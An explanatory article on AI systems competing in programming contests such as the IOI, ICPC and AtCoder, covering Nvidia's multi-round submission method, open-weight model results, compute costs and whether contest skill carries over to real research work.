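At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students competed individually on six problems worth 100 points each. Unlike the ICPC, the olympiad gives partial credit. OpenAI's system scored 533.29 and would have come sixth, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). It got full marks on three problems but lost 35 points on one of the other three. The winner, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23.

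The other loss came at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, which has two divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* explains that contestants in the algorithm division find exact solutions to mathematical problems, while those in the heuristic division try to score as high as they can on an open-ended task. GovTech reported that Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5 percent in the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025.

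The commenter may have been right. Romero pointed out that the ICPC is a team contest, so students lose time coordinating, and Bartek Klin, an Oxford computer scientist who coaches ICPC teams, made a similar point to reporters. A system that runs many copies of a model in parallel doesn't have this problem. But if the ICPC were a special case, people should have kept their lead in individual contests, and they lost it within a year.

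In July 2026 OpenAI entered an exhibition match in AtCoder's algorithm division. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder. No human solved problems C or E. OpenAI's system also beat every human in an exhibition in the heuristic division, so nobody won the extra prize of 600,000 yen that AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* lists for anyone who beat the AI and finished first.

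AtCoder's algorithm match is a better parallel to Deep Blue than the Baku finals were. Its finalists are among the world's best competitive programmers and don't have to be students, and the problems were harder for OpenAI's system than its developers had expected. Borys Minaiev, one of those developers and a member of the ITMO team that solved a full ICPC problem set in 2015, said the system usually finished earlier contests in under an hour. This time two problems were still unsolved after two hours, and the system needed about three hours to solve the first of them.

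The match didn't equalize computing power, however, and The Decoder's report gives no figure for how much OpenAI's system used.

### How did Nvidia's system beat the best olympiad contestant?

Nvidia has described its methods in far more detail than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did after the finals in Baku. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The best of the nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

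The system used a language model with 550 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Nvidia fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples, in this case solutions that another model had worked out step by step. During the contest the system tackled each problem in five rounds:

1. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs, grouped similar ones together and submitted one program from each of ten groups.
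2. The judge returned a score for each subtask, a version of the problem with its own limits on the input. The system put these scores and three of its earlier programs into the prompt for the next round.
3. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on 100 test inputs it had generated itself, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

That comes to 1,800 programs per problem, of which the system submitted 50, the most the olympiad allows. Nvidia compressed the model to get more attempts. This made it generate text 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the previous year's problems from 59.4 to 52.8 percent.

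The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants, no internet access, and the same limit of one submission per minute. It ran before the problems became public, so it can't have trained on them. But it ran on as many as 760 Nvidia GB300 chips at once, and the olympiad's organizers didn't supervise the run. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources weren't equal.

The lead over Xu was also fairly small. After the olympiad, Nvidia ran a simpler version of the system five more times on the same problems. Its scores averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have finished behind Xu.

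Repeated attempts raised scores substantially. On the 2025 olympiad problems, an earlier version of the Nvidia model averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds of feedback, while a gold medal required 438.3. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, given a single attempt at a medium reasoning setting, scored below the average contestant on all but one of the olympiad tasks compared, though contestants had up to 50 submissions per task. The claim that AI beats the best human is therefore true of these systems when they have a large computing budget, but it can be false of a similar model that answers once.

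A supervised AI contest would remove some of the doubt about such runs. The olympiad's organizers discussed holding one in 2026, according to the IOI International Committee's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). Its president, Sun Teck Tan, wanted a more formal event than in 2025. The committee had not yet agreed, but it set up a working group.

The ICPC has offered no second test, because the Dubai finals won't take place until April 2027. Neither its event page nor its *Schedule of Events* (2026), a July draft for the original November dates, mentions an AI track. That isn't strong evidence that there won't be one, since the published rules for Baku didn't mention one either.

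### Could anyone else do it?

Alongside the doubts about OpenAI's unreleased model, one Codeforces user asked how much such a result cost and when the public would get models this good. Another wondered whether the public GPT-5 could solve Problem C. Someone replied that GPT-5 had recently failed for more than 40 minutes to solve the first problem of a top-division Codeforces round.

When a model's weights (its trained parameters) are published, anyone with enough hardware can download them and check what the model can do. Several such models have since attempted the Baku problems.

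*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the Nvidia model of that name solved ten of the twelve, as many as Gemini had. It uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes it cheap to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported a gold-level result for its model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as Ficek and colleagues note. They also tested a range of models themselves:

| Model | Baku problems solved | Conditions |
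|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 10 | Up to 1,000 programs per problem |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 9.6 on average | Repeated rounds with the judge's verdicts |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 9.4 on average | Repeated rounds with the judge's verdicts |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.4 on average | One program per problem |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9 on average | One program per problem |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.5 on average | One program per problem |

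None of these runs took place during the contest. The problems and solutions were already public, so a model may have been trained on either. Nvidia removed the Baku problems from the training data for its two "CC" models, but it built them from existing models and trained them on the output of another. Any of those earlier models could have been trained on the problems.

The lowest score in the table, from gpt-oss-120b, is in some ways the most informative. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, a month before the contest, so it can't have learned the problems from copies posted afterward. It had one program per problem and no chance to correct mistakes, yet it solved 5.5 problems on average. The median student team solved six in five hours.

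The number of submissions matters when comparing the higher scores. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved eight problems within 100 submissions but needed more for A and I, even though 135 of the 139 student teams had solved I. If the 100 submissions are per problem, it had at least 100 rejections on each of those two, which would add at least 2,000 penalty minutes per problem. Beijing Jiaotong, the slowest team to solve ten problems, had 1,425 penalty minutes. Nemotron-Cascade 2 would still have come fourth and won gold. OpenAI's system needed 20 submissions for all twelve problems.

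Ficek and colleagues treat solving nine problems as matching the fourth-place team. The count matches, but a system that solved nine problems but had many submissions rejected would probably have missed gold because of penalty time.

According to the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), ByteDance's model Seed 2.0 Pro reached gold level with far fewer attempts, both on the Baku problems and on four Chinese regional contests from October and November 2025. It had eight tries per problem and couldn't run its code. It solved 73 percent of the problems across all five contests, more than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro under the same conditions.

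These results make the doubts about OpenAI's unreleased model matter less, because gold-level performance clearly didn't depend on anything that only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. They don't prove which model wrote OpenAI's twelfth solution, and none of the runs in the table solved all twelve problems.

Minaiev said in July 2026 that the model in the AtCoder match was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release publicly that week. He also said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the match's problems six months earlier.

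The cost of the Baku runs is still unknown, and other contests give only a rough idea of the range. Sakana AI says it spent $1,300 on computing when its agent beat 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. Nvidia's run at the olympiad was presumably far more expensive, but it used no more than 760 chips at once over ten hours of contest time. That is at most 7,600 chip-hours, which many companies could afford.

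### Does contest skill lead to useful work?

Lin and Cheng argued that the ICPC takes the same skills as designing drugs or microchips: understanding a complex problem, planning the steps and carrying them out without error. The comparison is partly right, but a drug designer has to do much more than solve short, fully specified problems whose answers a computer can check. Contestants also know that each problem has a solution, because the judges make sure of this before the contest, whereas a researcher can spend months on a question that turns out to have no good answer.

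Klin objected that the contest rewards speed, while the hardest problems in real life "take half a year to think about". The AtCoder match bears on this a little. Psyho, who followed it online, observed that earlier systems either found a solution quickly or got nowhere, while OpenAI's could fail repeatedly and still succeed after three hours. That is much less than half a year, but a system that can make progress after failing is at least the right kind for longer problems.

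The need for automatic checking is the harder limit to get around. Reinforcement learning on contest problems depends on such checking, and so do Nvidia's rounds of submissions. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a program will be easy to maintain or whether a customer asked for the right thing. Even inventing a good contest problem takes judgment that has no such test. At the olympiad committee's February meeting, Bartosz Kostka reported that nine of the 57 problems proposed for 2026 were low-quality and generated by AI. The people who sent them may have used weak models or put in little effort, so this is better evidence of how people were using AI than of what the best systems could do.

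After Baku, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad wrote that "the next frontier is the discovery of new knowledge," in a post that Ticong quoted. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with its size, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). That was new knowledge of the kind Rohaninejad meant, but a computer had checked the proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and most software work and drug design allow no such check.
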